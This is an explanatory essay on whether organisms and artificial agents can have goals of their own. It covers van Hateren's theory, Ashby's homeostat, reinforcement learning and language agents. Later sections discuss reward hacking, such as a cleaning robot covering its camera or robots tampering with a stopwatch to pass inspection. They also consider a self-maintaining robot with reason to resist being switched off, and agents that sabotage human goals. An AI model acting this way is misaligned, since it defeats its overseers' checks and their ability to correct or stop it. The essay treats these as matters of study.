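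In 2014 he conjectured that an animal experiences these changes in its f_est. Just as a changing electric field produces a magnetic field, changing an animal's estimate might produce something new. A human infant would first be conscious of its mother, then build an internal model of her that let it continue the exchange when she was away. It would become conscious of objects by watching how she deals with them, and of itself by noticing her attention to it. Language and silent thought would develop from the same exchanges. On this view, experience is unified because an animal has only one f_est to change.

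*A theory of consciousness* (van Hateren, 2019) gives a more detailed mechanism. An animal can only communicate an internal estimate by doing something visible or audible that will produce a similar estimate in another animal. Suppose an infant sees a smile of strength 3, and part of its estimator doubles this to give an estimate of 6. To communicate the estimate, the infant has to work back from 6 to a smile of strength 3.

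This *inversion* is difficult because the estimator keeps changing as the infant develops, so evolution could not have supplied a fixed rule for reversing it. Van Hateren borrows a solution from electronics. The brain runs a possible smile, û, through its own estimator *X*, compares the result with the estimate *x*, and amplifies the difference by a factor *G*:

$$\hat{u} = G\,(x - X\hat{u})$$

If *x* is 6 and the estimator doubles its input, û is 2.86 when *G* is 10 and 2.99 when *G* is 100. û approaches 3 as *G* increases, and the brain never needs a separate description of how the estimator works. If the estimator began to triple its input instead, the same circuit would produce the new inverse.

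The estimator can't run forwards and take part in this loop at the same time, so van Hateren supposes that it alternates between the two, about ten times a second in primates. He locates the process in the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. A layer of inhibitory cells in the thalamus would do the subtraction. In his account, consciousness occurs only during inversion. An animal can also feed the result back to itself in a kind of internal dialogue, which is how van Hateren explains why it can consciously experience a landscape without communicating about it.

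Inversion could be useful without being felt, so the theory must also explain why it is felt. Van Hateren argues that the accuracy of the inversion helps cause later fitness, and that this cause adds something to the effects of its parts. The cause also lies entirely inside the brain, whereas fitness depends partly on the outside world. He thinks it plausible that an individual would sense such a cause, just as it would surely sense a material object that kept appearing in its head.

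This is the weakest part of the theory. It relies on the same doubtful claim about extra causal power as his argument for genuine goals. People also don't generally sense what is in their heads. A brain tumour can grow for a long time before anyone notices it, and even then the person feels a headache or loses some ability. So something can be a real, localised cause in the brain without being felt.

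Van Hateren thinks mammals, birds and some reptiles are the animals most likely to be conscious, and that distress calls are a sign of consciousness. He notes that fish and amphibians lack the relevant structure in the thalamus, although other pathways might serve the same function. Octopuses are a difficult case because many researchers consider them good candidates for consciousness, even though they live mostly alone and never know their parents.

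His account of goals could survive even if the theory of consciousness were wrong. That theory needs f_est, but the goal loop doesn't need communication, inversion or a thalamus. If biologists found an f_est in bacteria and neuroscientists disproved the two-stage loop, bacteria would still have whatever goals the f_est gave them. If f_est turned out not to exist, both theories would fail.

However, van Hateren says one can't rule out that an individual weakly senses its forward estimate, even without inversion. He doesn't count this as consciousness in the usual sense, because the individual couldn't communicate it. But if every estimate came with some faint experience, goals and experience would occur together in all organisms, and it would be much harder to show that one didn't need the other.

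### Goals that people don't notice

If goals don't depend on consciousness, people might sometimes pursue one without being aware of it. Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts argued in *The Unconscious Will* (2010) that this happens often. In an experiment they published with Hans Marien in 2008, words about physical effort appeared on a screen too briefly for volunteers to read them. Some volunteers also saw positive words such as "good" straight afterwards. The volunteers then squeezed a handgrip when told to. The effort words alone made them start squeezing sooner, but they squeezed harder only if they had also seen the positive words. Custers and Aarts concluded that the brain can prepare an action and attach a positive value to it without the person being aware of either step.

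In other experiments, people can read the words but don't notice their influence, which psychologists call *priming*. John Bargh and colleagues reported in 2001 that volunteers who had searched a puzzle for words like "win" and "achieve" found more words in later puzzles than other volunteers did. Another experiment tested persistence, which is one of the usual signs of a goal. When a voice told volunteers to stop working on a word game, more than half of those who had seen achievement words carried on, compared with about a fifth of the others.

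Later experiments have cast doubt on several of these findings. Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) tried twice to reproduce the effect of achievement words on performance and found no effect. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated a famous experiment in which words about old age had made people walk more slowly, but the words had no effect when the walking was timed automatically. In a second experiment, people did walk more slowly, but only when the experimenters expected them to, so the experimenters may have influenced them unintentionally.

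A 2016 analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies of how words affect behaviour. It found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, and a larger one when the words concerned a goal that people valued. This suggests the effect is real, though combining studies can exaggerate its size if researchers tended not to publish their failures. It is reasonable to believe that unnoticed cues sometimes strengthen a goal a little. There is much less support for the claim that they regularly take control of behaviour.

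Even perfect replications would not settle whether a bacterium can have a goal. Volunteers who squeezed harder knew they were squeezing a handgrip, and they were unaware of what had increased their effort, not of the goal. They had also spent years consciously learning what effort is and when it is worthwhile. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can say that the unconscious goal got its aboutness from those experiences, and Searle can add that it could have become conscious. Dickinson and Balleine can say that the positive words worked only because people had once felt good things as good.

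Physiologists had a similar argument about frogs in the 1850s. Eduard Pflüger removed a frog's head and put acid on its side, and the frog wiped the acid off with the nearest foot. If he cut off that foot, the frog made a few useless attempts and then often used the other one. Pflüger concluded that there was consciousness in the spinal cord. Hermann Lotze replied that the spinal cord was only repeating what it had acquired while the frog still had a brain and could feel. Most people today would reject Pflüger's conclusion, but Lotze's reply shows why testing whether goals require consciousness would take a creature that had never been conscious.

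### Drives and chosen goals

Heylighen gives consciousness a role in only some goals. All living things have a drive to maintain and reproduce themselves. A bacterium can act on this drive only in response to what it senses now, whereas an animal with a complex brain can also respond to situations it merely conceives of.

Heylighen describes these conceived situations as a landscape in which some places attract the animal and others repel it. In conscious reflection, the animal explores this landscape and selects a destination that seems both valuable and reachable. Its many standards of value may favor different destinations. He thinks the animal resolves such conflicts in the *global workspace*, where, according to several theories of consciousness, information becomes available to many brain processes at once. He calls the ability to choose one's own goals in this way *autotely*, and attributes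 it to humans and probably other mammals.

Van Hateren's theory makes this distinction hard to see. A shopper who decides to fast for a day is hungry, and the food component of her f_est is presumably low, but she walks past the bakery because she has compared eating with a reason for not eating. A bacterium has a goal, but it can't compare that goal with an alternative.

It is unclear whether an agent has to be conscious to choose its goals. Exploring possible outcomes is planning, and nothing about comparing distant outcomes requires experience. Global workspace theory explains how information from one part of the brain reaches the others. Heylighen distinguishes the ability to examine and report one's mental processes from subjective experience, which he considers deeper and more elusive. His argument at most connects choosing goals with the ability to examine and report. The two may always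 occur together in mammals, but he would need a separate argument to show that a creature with a workspace and no experience couldn't choose its goals.

### What evidence could settle it?

One way to test how much people can do without awareness is to study people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and can respond to things they say they don't see. Experimenters could teach them which signals go with which of two foods, make one food unpleasant, and then show the signals in the blind part of their visual field. If people still chose the signal for the better food, they would be comparing outcomes using information they weren't aware of. If they could do this only with signals they consciously saw, that would support Heylighen's view that choosing between outcomes takes conscious reflection.

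Van Hateren's theory suggests a more direct test of incentive learning. He predicts that well-timed interference with the second stage of the thalamic loop would suppress consciousness while leaving unconscious processing largely intact. Researchers would first have to confirm this in people, who could report whether their experience had stopped. They could then interfere in the same way while rats tasted the sugar that had made them ill. If the rats later pressed less for sugar, they would have learned that it was bad without feeling sick, and Dickinson and Balleine's argument would fail. If the rats kept pressing even though their bodies had still reacted with disgust, feeling would look necessary for valuing an outcome, at least in rats.

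The second result would not by itself show that bacteria lack goals, because a bacterium doesn't need to transfer values from one system to another. The first result would not persuade Searle, who could explain the rats' learning by a mechanism and a function, as he would explain a plant's turning. He would have more trouble if biologists altered a bacterium's fitness in ways its ancestors had never met and found that its variability still followed its overall fitness. The hypothesis that the bacterium is estimating how well it is doing would predict all of these cases, whereas a list of chemical causes would explain them only one at a time. Searle could still refuse to call this aboutness, but he would have to explain what the word adds, since the prediction doesn't depend on it.

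## What would an artificial agent need for its goals to be its own?

If having a goal doesn't require feeling anything, a machine could have goals of its own without being conscious. In his 2015 paper on artificial agents, van Hateren works out what such a machine would need under his theory. He concludes that people would have compelling reasons not to build one even if they could.

Van Hateren contrasts such a machine with robots that engineers evolve for speed. The engineers test how fast each design moves across a flat surface, copy the fastest ones with small random changes, and repeat. After many rounds the robots are fast. The engineers chose speed as the criterion for copying, though an onlooker might say that the robots are trying to get across the surface. For an antelope, running fast is only a sub-goal, and its descendants could give it up for hiding if hiding left them with more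 offspring. The robots' descendants can't give up speed, because slow robots don't get copied. He says that the goals of such robots "remain parasitic on human goals".

### Reproduction, an estimate and a loop

On his theory, an artificial agent would have goals of its own if it met three conditions:

- It reproduces, and selection among its offspring is strong.
- Something inside it estimates its own reproductive success.
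- That estimate controls how much it varies at random.

The speed robots meet only the reproduction condition, and only because engineers copy them. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) remove the engineers' preferences by simulating agents that have no explicit rewards or learning objectives and evolve only through reproduction, mutation and natural selection. But van Hateren would still call high fitness an apparent goal of these agents unless they evolved an internal estimate of their fitness.

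An agent that met all three conditions would be hard to build. It would have to gather its own materials and energy and make copies of itself. Its initial design would have to be capable of evolving indefinitely. It would also need a first version of f_est that was accurate enough to be useful and could itself evolve.

### The dilemma

If engineers solved all this, the agents would sometimes multiply exponentially, which van Hateren calls a plague, and would compete with living things, including people, for resources. Their overall goal would be their own reproduction, and nothing would make it agree with what people want.

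An alternative is to keep the loop but give it a different estimate, which van Hateren calls g_est. In a robot built for speed, g_est would be high when the robot moved fast, so slow robots would vary a lot and fast ones only a little. This is the same setup as the comb simulation, except that speed, a useful property, replaces body size.

Van Hateren sees two problems with assigning a robot a goal such as speed. First, g_est would no longer be about anything. The fitness estimate is about fitness because the loop benefits an organism only when the two match, but a robot's reproduction may have little to do with its speed. Second, g_est is part of the robot, so it can change as the robots evolve. Suppose most robots put all their effort into speed and leave one copy each per generation. One robot in a thousand has a slightly different g_est, puts some of its effort into collecting spare parts,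 and leaves 1.1 copies on average. After 100 generations, about 93% of the robots will be of the kind that collects parts. Selection will have shifted the assigned goal towards reproduction without any robot trying to change it.

Van Hateren expects this *goal drift* to be slow in agents as simple as bacteria or insects and much faster in intelligent ones, because intelligence requires an agent to keep forming new sub-goals during its life. He thinks engineers could conceivably seal g_est off from the parts of the agent that change, but this might stop agents from adjusting what they mean by symbols such as "danger" to match one another.

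Van Hateren's claim that the drift is inevitable if engineers can't isolate g_est seems too strong. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) point out that when simulated agents learn from rewards and can choose whether to mate, they may learn not to. In another simulation, described in *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution*, Marriott and Chebib (2014) found that selection for learning can suppress selection for reproduction. A lineage that stops reproducing will still be replaced by those that continue, so van Hateren is probably right if the agents compete freely for long enough.

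People could also control how the agents copy themselves. In a footnote, van Hateren cites animal husbandry as proof that this can keep self-reproducing agents in line with human goals. He adds that if the agents were intelligent enough to reason with symbols, forcing them to comply would presumably be unethical, and they would resist and might sabotage those goals.

The footnote weakens his dilemma more than he seems to notice. If a farmer breeds only from the cows that give the most milk, a cow's expected number of calves depends on her milk yield, so an internal estimate of milk yield would partly be an estimate of fitness. Likewise, if people copy robots only for their speed, g_est does match the robots' reproductive success, which restores the link that made the estimate about something. The goal is also not obviously borrowed just because the selector has purposes, since nobody attributes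 an antelope's goals to the lions and droughts that determine which antelopes reproduce.

However, the robots' ultimate goal would then be to get copied, and speed would be a means to that. If a robot could get copied more often by interfering with the stopwatch, selection would favour that too.

### Ashby's homeostat

Some existing machines meet part of van Hateren's list. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built one, the *homeostat*, in the 1940s and described it in his 1952 book *Design for a Brain*. It has four units, each with a pivoting magnet. Each unit sends out a current that depends on how far its magnet has swung, and this current pushes on the other three magnets. With some wirings the magnets settle in the centre and return there after a push, but with others they swing further and further out.

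When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a rotary switch in its unit moves to the next of 25 settings, which changes the wiring. Ashby took the values of the settings from a table of random numbers. Four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and the machine keeps moving through them until the magnets return to the centre. In one test of a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting restored stability. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The machine reached a wiring that was stable with the fibre in place but became unstable when he removed the fibre.

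Ashby compares the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. An automatic pilot connected to the wing flaps the wrong way round would make every roll worse and never correct itself. A homeostat in its place would rewire itself until it held the plane level. Unlike a thermostat with a broken heater, the homeostat detects that its response isn't working and changes it. This is modulated variability in an all-or-nothing form. In Ashby's definition of trial and error, each new trial is not better than the last "but only different".

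The homeostat thus has a success estimate that controls random change, and it doesn't reproduce. But it has no stake in the result. Ashby chose the 45° limit, and the machine would not be harmed if its magnets stayed at the extremes. He could also train it by forcing one of its magnets to an extreme position whenever it responded to a push in a way he had forbidden. After two such punishments, it gave the response he wanted.

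Ashby thought that animals adapt in the same way, with limits on *essential variables*, such as those that must stay within a certain range for the animal to live. These limits matter to the animal because crossing them is fatal. Engineers later used the idea in robots. Di Paolo (2006) describes a light-seeking robot that used the activity of its own neurons as the essential variables and adapted after its left and right vision were swapped. But a robot doesn't fall apart when a neuron is too active, so these limits are more like the homeostat's than an animal's.

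### An inherited sense of what is good

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman described simulated creatures that come closer to van Hateren's conditions. The creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each has two small neural networks. The *action network* chooses where to move. The *evaluation network* rates how good the creature's present situation is. A creature inherits its evaluation network, which stays fixed throughout its life, while its action network changes as it learns. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, give the learning signal as

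$$r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$$

where *E* is the evaluation. If a creature steps towards a plant and its evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the signal is positive and that step becomes more likely in similar situations. If the evaluation falls, the step becomes less likely.

No one scores these creatures. In the 2026 version, they can reproduce once their energy passes 60 units, and reproducing uses 50. A creature whose evaluation network rated carnivores highly would learn to approach them and probably die before reproducing. The evaluation therefore has the kind of standard of correctness van Hateren describes, since it helps the creature only if it matches what is good for the creature's survival and reproduction.

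Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt this world because the original paper left out many settings and statistics. They simulated each type of creature 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run, and recorded how long the population lasted.

| Creatures | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 |
| Random walk | 863.8 |
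| Evolution only | 836.9 |

Creatures with both evolution and learning did best, but mostly because of learning. Those that learned without evolution survived almost as long, even though selection had not improved their evaluation networks. Those that evolved without learning did worse than creatures that walked at random. The rebuilt world therefore gives only weak evidence that selection produced a useful evaluation network, though the runs may have been too short for it to do so. Kevin Kelly reports in *Out of Control* that successful individuals in Ackley and Littman's original world could live for 25,000 steps, more than twelve times the length of a whole run in the rebuilt one.

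Ackley could misjudge what counted as fitness even in the small world he had designed. Kelly also describes how Ackley edited the genes of some evolved creatures so that they could use resources they had been ignoring. The edited individuals flourished, but their populations were always smaller than the naturally evolved ones, and Ackley doubted that they would last 300 generations.

These creatures reproduce and carry an inherited success estimate, but the estimate directs their learning and doesn't set how much they vary. Van Hateren would therefore say that they lack genuine goals. I doubt that only random variation can give an agent a goal, so they seem to me better candidates for having goals than he would allow. Later researchers have continued in this direction. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), for instance, uses learning agents whose rewards evolve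 instead of coming from a human designer.

### Value functions

In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, designers decide what to reward and the agent learns to get as much reward as it can. Many such agents have a *value function*, V, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation onwards. It is a success estimate, and the agent improves it by means of a *prediction error*:

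$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *s* is the old situation, *s′* is the new one, *r* is the reward received in moving between them, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a delivery robot assigns a doorway a value of 4. It goes through into a corridor with an assigned value of 10 and receives a reward of −1 for the electricity used. With γ at 0.9, the prediction error is −1 + (0.9 × 10) − 4 = 4. The doorway was better than estimated, so the robot raises the doorway's value by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is a tenth, the new value is 4.4.

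If the reward is zero and γ is 1, the error is the change in value from one step to the next, which is the same signal that Ackley and Littman's creatures learn from. But the robot corrects its value function through its own experience of rewards, whereas only selection could correct a creature's evaluation network.

The value function can therefore be right or wrong about future reward, and its errors usually reduce the reward the robot receives. In that respect it resembles f_est. But the designers could reverse the sign of every reward, and the same robot would learn just as efficiently to avoid delivering anything, so its goal, like the thermostat's, is set by its designers.

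Generating the reward inside the agent isn't enough to make its goals its own. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, trained simulated fish with no outside reward. Each fish compared a frozen model of how its world used to behave with a model it was still learning, and its reward depended on how the mismatch between them changed. When swimming had no effect, the simulated fish sometimes gave up, as real zebrafish do. This is a good model of the animal's behaviour, but researchers wrote the formula for the reward, and a simulated fish that earned no reward would be no worse off.

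### Two animats with the same score

Perhaps we should first ask whether there is a single agent for a goal to belong to. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two simulated organisms, or animats, that do the same task perfectly but have different internal structures. An animat must catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Its brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four elements between them. Albantakis and her colleagues evolved 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 of the populations produced animats with perfect scores.

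In one of the two brains, signals pass only forwards, from sensors to motors. In the other, two inner elements also affect each other. Albantakis measures this difference with Φ ("phi"), which is roughly the information lost when one divides a system at its weakest point. Φ is zero for the forward-only brain, because at least one part of it is unaffected by the rest. She concludes that this brain is only a cascade of switches, and that any boundary around it would be an observer's choice. In the other brain, the two elements that affect each other have a Φ above zero and form a small unit with its own boundary.

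For Albantakis, an observer who watches both animats and says they are trying to catch the small blocks is describing the experimenters' selection rule, which an animat needn't contain. Larger animats, with ten inner elements, still carried only about 0.6 bits of information about similar surroundings beyond what their sensors were registering at that moment.

Her comparison clearly shows that we can't tell from perfect performance alone what is performing the task. It is less clear that Φ identifies the owner of a goal. Two elements that affect each other are enough to raise Φ above zero, so two thermostats wired together in the right way would presumably have a positive Φ too. Albantakis doesn't claim that the connected animat has goals, and says that such animats are still a long way from agents with goals of their own. Her measure also comes from *integrated information theory*, a theory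 of consciousness, and she writes of what it takes to "experience" goals. Someone who wants to explain goals without consciousness would need a separate reason to think that integration matters.

One possible practical reason is that an agent would probably need feedback to combine many signals over time into one estimate of how it was doing. Feedback gave no obvious advantage in this easy task, where six of the 13 perfect populations had evolved feedback connections. But when the task required more memory, with blocks of sizes 3 and 6 to catch and sizes 4 and 5 to avoid, the animats evolved more integrated brains. The animats have no estimate of how they are doing, though, and the experimenters' program did all the copying, so on van Hateren's theory neither animat has a goal of its own.

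### Is reproduction really necessary?

In van Hateren's theory, reproduction lets the few random changes that succeed make up for the many that fail. It also keeps f_est accurate, because lineages with poor estimates die out.

Processes other than reproduction can also make up for failures. The organism with forms A and B spent 80% of its time in the better form without reproducing, and the homeostat finds a stable wiring by itself. Both only have to survive their bad trials. Surviving them is easier for a program than for an antelope, because an engineer can save a copy of the program before each change and restore it if the change goes wrong.

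Training and copying can also keep an estimate accurate, perhaps better than biological reproduction can. Ackley and Littman compared two ways of evolving about a million small programs. The programs passed on either the code they had inherited or the code as improved during their lifetimes, which biological parents generally can't do with what they learn. According to *Out of Control*, passing on the improvements led to solutions almost twice as good on complicated problems. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that neural networks learned faster when a genetic algorithm alternated with ordinary training. *Illuminating The Three Dogmas Of Reinforcement Learning Under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that evolutionary processes could plausibly take place within a single living brain.

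Suppose that a company trains ten versions of a delivery robot's program, deletes the eight worst, and makes varied copies of the other two. This is selection, because the versions differ, copies resemble their originals, and some versions leave more copies than others. If a version contained an estimate of how likely it was to be kept, and the estimate affected how much it varied, it would meet van Hateren's conditions in much the way that a farm animal does. Training alone, by contrast, adjusts one program towards a target, and the program continues to exist however badly it performs. Training can give an estimate something to be right or wrong about, but it doesn't by itself make the agent's continued existence depend on the estimate being right.

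An agent could have that dependence without reproducing. The example of the mule suggested that an estimate of how well an animal is staying alive is enough for most of its goals, as one would expect if self-maintenance grounds them. A robot on a remote planet might have to find its own power and replace its own worn parts. If it kept an overall estimate of its condition and changed its behaviour when the estimate fell, it would have a stake in the accuracy of that estimate, even if it were the only robot of its kind.

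This would make the dilemma less severe. A single robot can't multiply out of control, and selection can't make its goals drift, though learning might still change them. But the conflict with people would remain, because a robot with the goal of keeping itself running has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

### Reward hacking

An agent *hacks* its reward when it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Suppose a cleaning robot gets more reward when its camera detects less dirt. It can increase its reward by cleaning the floor or by covering the camera.

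Curiosity can go wrong in the same way. To make agents explore, designers sometimes reward them for encountering things they can't predict. Keller and colleagues note that such agents can get stuck on whatever is inherently unpredictable. Suppose a new room gives a robot a reward of 3 on the first visit and half the previous reward on each later visit, while every coin toss gives it 0.69. By the fourth visit the room gives only 0.375, so the robot earns more by tossing the coin forever, even though its designers wanted it to learn about its surroundings.

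In both cases a success estimate has come apart from its target. In his theory of consciousness, van Hateren measures the quality of an organism's estimate *x* of its fitness *f* as

$$Q = \frac{1}{E[\,|x - f|\,]}$$

which is one divided by the average size of the error. We can apply this to the cleaning robot by putting the cleanliness of the floor in place of fitness. If the robot's estimate is usually off by 1 on a ten-point scale, Q is 1. If it covers the camera, so that it registers 10 while the floor is really a 2, the error is 8 and Q drops to 0.125.

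But the robot may not have made a mistake. Its value function correctly predicted that covering the camera would bring a lot of reward. The designers made the mistake, because the reward they chose didn't match what they wanted. The robot also loses nothing by covering the camera unless someone checks the floor. When an insect lays its eggs on a car bonnet, by contrast, the insect's own estimate is wrong, and its eggs die.

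If people check the floors and scrap the robots that leave them dirty, covering the camera becomes a mistake by a standard that affects the robot too. Selection will then improve the match between the robots' estimates and whatever the inspectors can detect. Suppose a robot that cleans properly leaves one copy on average, while one that covers its camera and passes inspection leaves 2.5 because of its perfect scores. If the inspectors catch half of the robots that cover their cameras, those robots leave 1.25 copies on average and the behavior spreads, but if they catch 70%, the average falls to 0.75 and the behavior dies out. Under the weaker inspections, a robot that accurately estimated its own fitness would correctly register a covered camera as a success.

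## Do present AI systems meet any of these conditions?

Most AI systems people now use run on a *large language model*, a neural network trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing and then trained further to give useful answers. A *language agent* connects such a model to a memory, and often to tools such as a web browser, so it can work on one task over many steps. These systems come closer than a thermostat to meeting some of the stricter conditions, such as planning and keeping an estimate of success. Researchers disagree about whether that gives them goals of their own.

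### Acquired preferences

Heylighen argues that present AI systems do not meet these conditions. Organisms have a drive to maintain themselves, whereas a language model does not rebuild any part of itself. Staff and machinery maintain the electricity supply to its data centre, and the supply has no influence on the model's answers. If the power failed, the model would stop. People also keep AI systems for their usefulness, not for their ability to survive and reproduce unaided. Heylighen concludes that these systems have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values.

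He adds that nothing can upset a language model in a lasting way. An insult changes a person's hormones and muscle tension and affects how they treat the next person they meet. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so a model that has just written that a message made it anxious will answer another user exactly as it would have otherwise. This is less true of a language agent, whose saved notes carry over from one session to the next.

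Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the broader claim that every algorithm works in a "small world", where its rules and symbols already define every problem. An organism lives in a "large world" and first has to work out which of countless features matter, given its needs. Engineers can impose a motivation on a machine from outside, but Jaeger and colleagues think true motivation comes only from precariousness, the constant risk of falling apart.

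The two denials are less compatible than they seem. Heylighen thinks language models do pick out what is relevant, because they have learned from human writing what people care about. If he is right, a system can handle open-ended problems without being precarious, and Jaeger and colleagues' argument has to rest on precariousness alone. That would exclude today's language models but not every machine that runs a program, because the self-repairing robot on a remote planet would also be precarious.

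### A party in Smallville

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some language agents already have beliefs and desires. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a language agent with a written backstory and a growing file of memories. A language model rates how important the memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited other residents around town, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan.

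Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check this agent against the main philosophical theories of desire. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the party planner has that disposition. On Dennett's view, an agent has a desire if attributing it makes sense of the agent's behaviour, and a desire to hold the party explains what the agent's conversations that day had in common. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required inner representations that have meaning and cause behaviour, which the agent has as English sentences in a file.

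The agent would lack desires only on theories that require a desire to involve feeling or to work much as it does in a human brain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think that such agents may have *wellbeing*, meaning that their lives can go better or worse for them. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied, whether or not the owner feels anything. They support this by imagining a being that acts like a human but has no experiences. They find it implausible that its satisfied desires would begin to count only once it gained a single, unchanging experience of a plain white field. They think the chance that some AI systems have wellbeing is high enough to matter, but they don't claim to have proved that any do.

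The sentence about the party helps cause the agent's behavior, so the goal is more than an observer's way of describing that behavior. But a thermostat's setting also helps cause what the thermostat does. The researchers wrote the sentence, and if they had written "funeral" instead of "party", the agent would presumably have planned a funeral just as readily.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a condition that excludes puppets. A puppet has no desires because each of its movements comes from the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. The Smallville agent passes, since nobody chose its individual actions. A thermostat also passes, because the householder doesn't think about each click of the heater. Meeting the condition shows that the agent acts on its own, but not that it has a goal of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about language models without a memory and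 a planning routine, because the desires of these models may not be stable enough for the models to count as agents.

### Plans that nobody programmed

The Smallville agents plan because a program prompts the language model to write a plan. Other networks have learned to plan without such a prompt. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so carelessly pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned from rewards alone, and its designers gave it no model of the puzzle or procedure for planning.

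Bush and colleagues first looked inside the network for signals that corresponded to concepts a planner would need. They then followed how these signals built up into a plan. Finally, they altered the plans and found that this changed the network's moves. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the network began to play better when given extra time to compute, which is another sign of planning. The network's method resembled a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the solution at the same time.

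The last step shows that this network's plans guide what it does. This is still uncertain for rats, whose place cells represent possible paths but may not guide the choice between them. The network also works backwards from an end-point, which is how Friston and colleagues distinguished "intentional" systems from merely "sentient" ones. So the network is a good example of planning, and it has a goal according to theories that require a goal to be a represented future state. But it got that goal from a reward that its designers chose.

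*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves mathematically that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. For example, suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a robot will press it ten times. The robot can choose between two goals: that the door opens at most *k* times, or that it opens more than *k* times. If it always picks the likelier goal, it will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7. From this switch, we can infer that the robot is using an estimate of roughly 70%, without looking inside it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents whose own choices are partly random.

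These proofs strengthen the case that a capable AI system has the kind of forward-looking model that Beni and Friston consider necessary for intended goals. They don't help show that the system's goals are its own, because they apply to agents that will pursue whichever of many goals someone gives them.

### Neurons that track success

A language model may also contain something like a success estimate. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signals that track how likely a model is to answer a question correctly. They define the value of a partial answer as the chance that the model will reach the right result if it continues. If six in ten continuations would be right, the value is 0.6. If the model then makes a mistake in the next paragraph, and only two in ten continuations would be right, the value drops by 0.4.

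Xu and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict this value from the model's internal state, using fewer than 1% of the model's neurons. Here, a neuron is one of the numbers that make up the internal state at one layer. The predictions were only moderately good before the model had written anything, but much better by the end of the answer. A second small group of neurons tracked changes in value. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical error. Xu and colleagues call these "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected.

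To find out whether the model uses these signals, they set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average across four layers, but zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6%. They then tested one of these layers on other kinds of questions.

| Test | What it requires | Normal accuracy | Without value neurons |
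|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Removing the neurons clearly damaged reasoning but barely affected factual recall. This fits the idea that the model uses an estimate of its own progress, but there are other explanations. Xu and colleagues warn that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that carry unusually large signals, which might matter for reasons unrelated to success. In one layer, removing neurons that a standard method identifies as important without reference to reward also cut accuracy to 48.2%. Reasoning also usually takes a longer answer than recalling a fact, so small errors have more chance to build up.

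Even if the model does use the estimate, van Hateren's theory also requires the estimate to control how much the model varies at random, which Xu and colleagues did not test. Researchers could test this by slightly reducing the value neurons' activity while the model works on an unchanged problem, and measuring whether its probabilities for the next word become more spread out. If they did, the model would have a form of modulated variability, but the estimate would still be about getting the answer right. Misjudging its chances on a mathematics problem does not make a model more likely to stop existing, so the result would not support accounts based on fitness or self-maintenance.

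### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to put a number on how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's intentional stance and measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. For a single decision with *n* options, their measure is

$$\text{MEG} = E\left[\ln p(d) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where *d* is what the system does and *p*(*d*) is the probability that the best goal-based prediction gave to it. The prediction allows for an imperfect agent but otherwise assumes as little as possible.

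Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the score is 0.69. If it does so 80% of the time, the score is 0.19, and if it moves at random, the score is zero. A score of 0.69 means that each move is twice as likely under the goal hypothesis as under random behaviour, so ten such moves are about a thousand times as likely. Van Hateren's probability ratios for simulated lineages work similarly. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its moves equally well.

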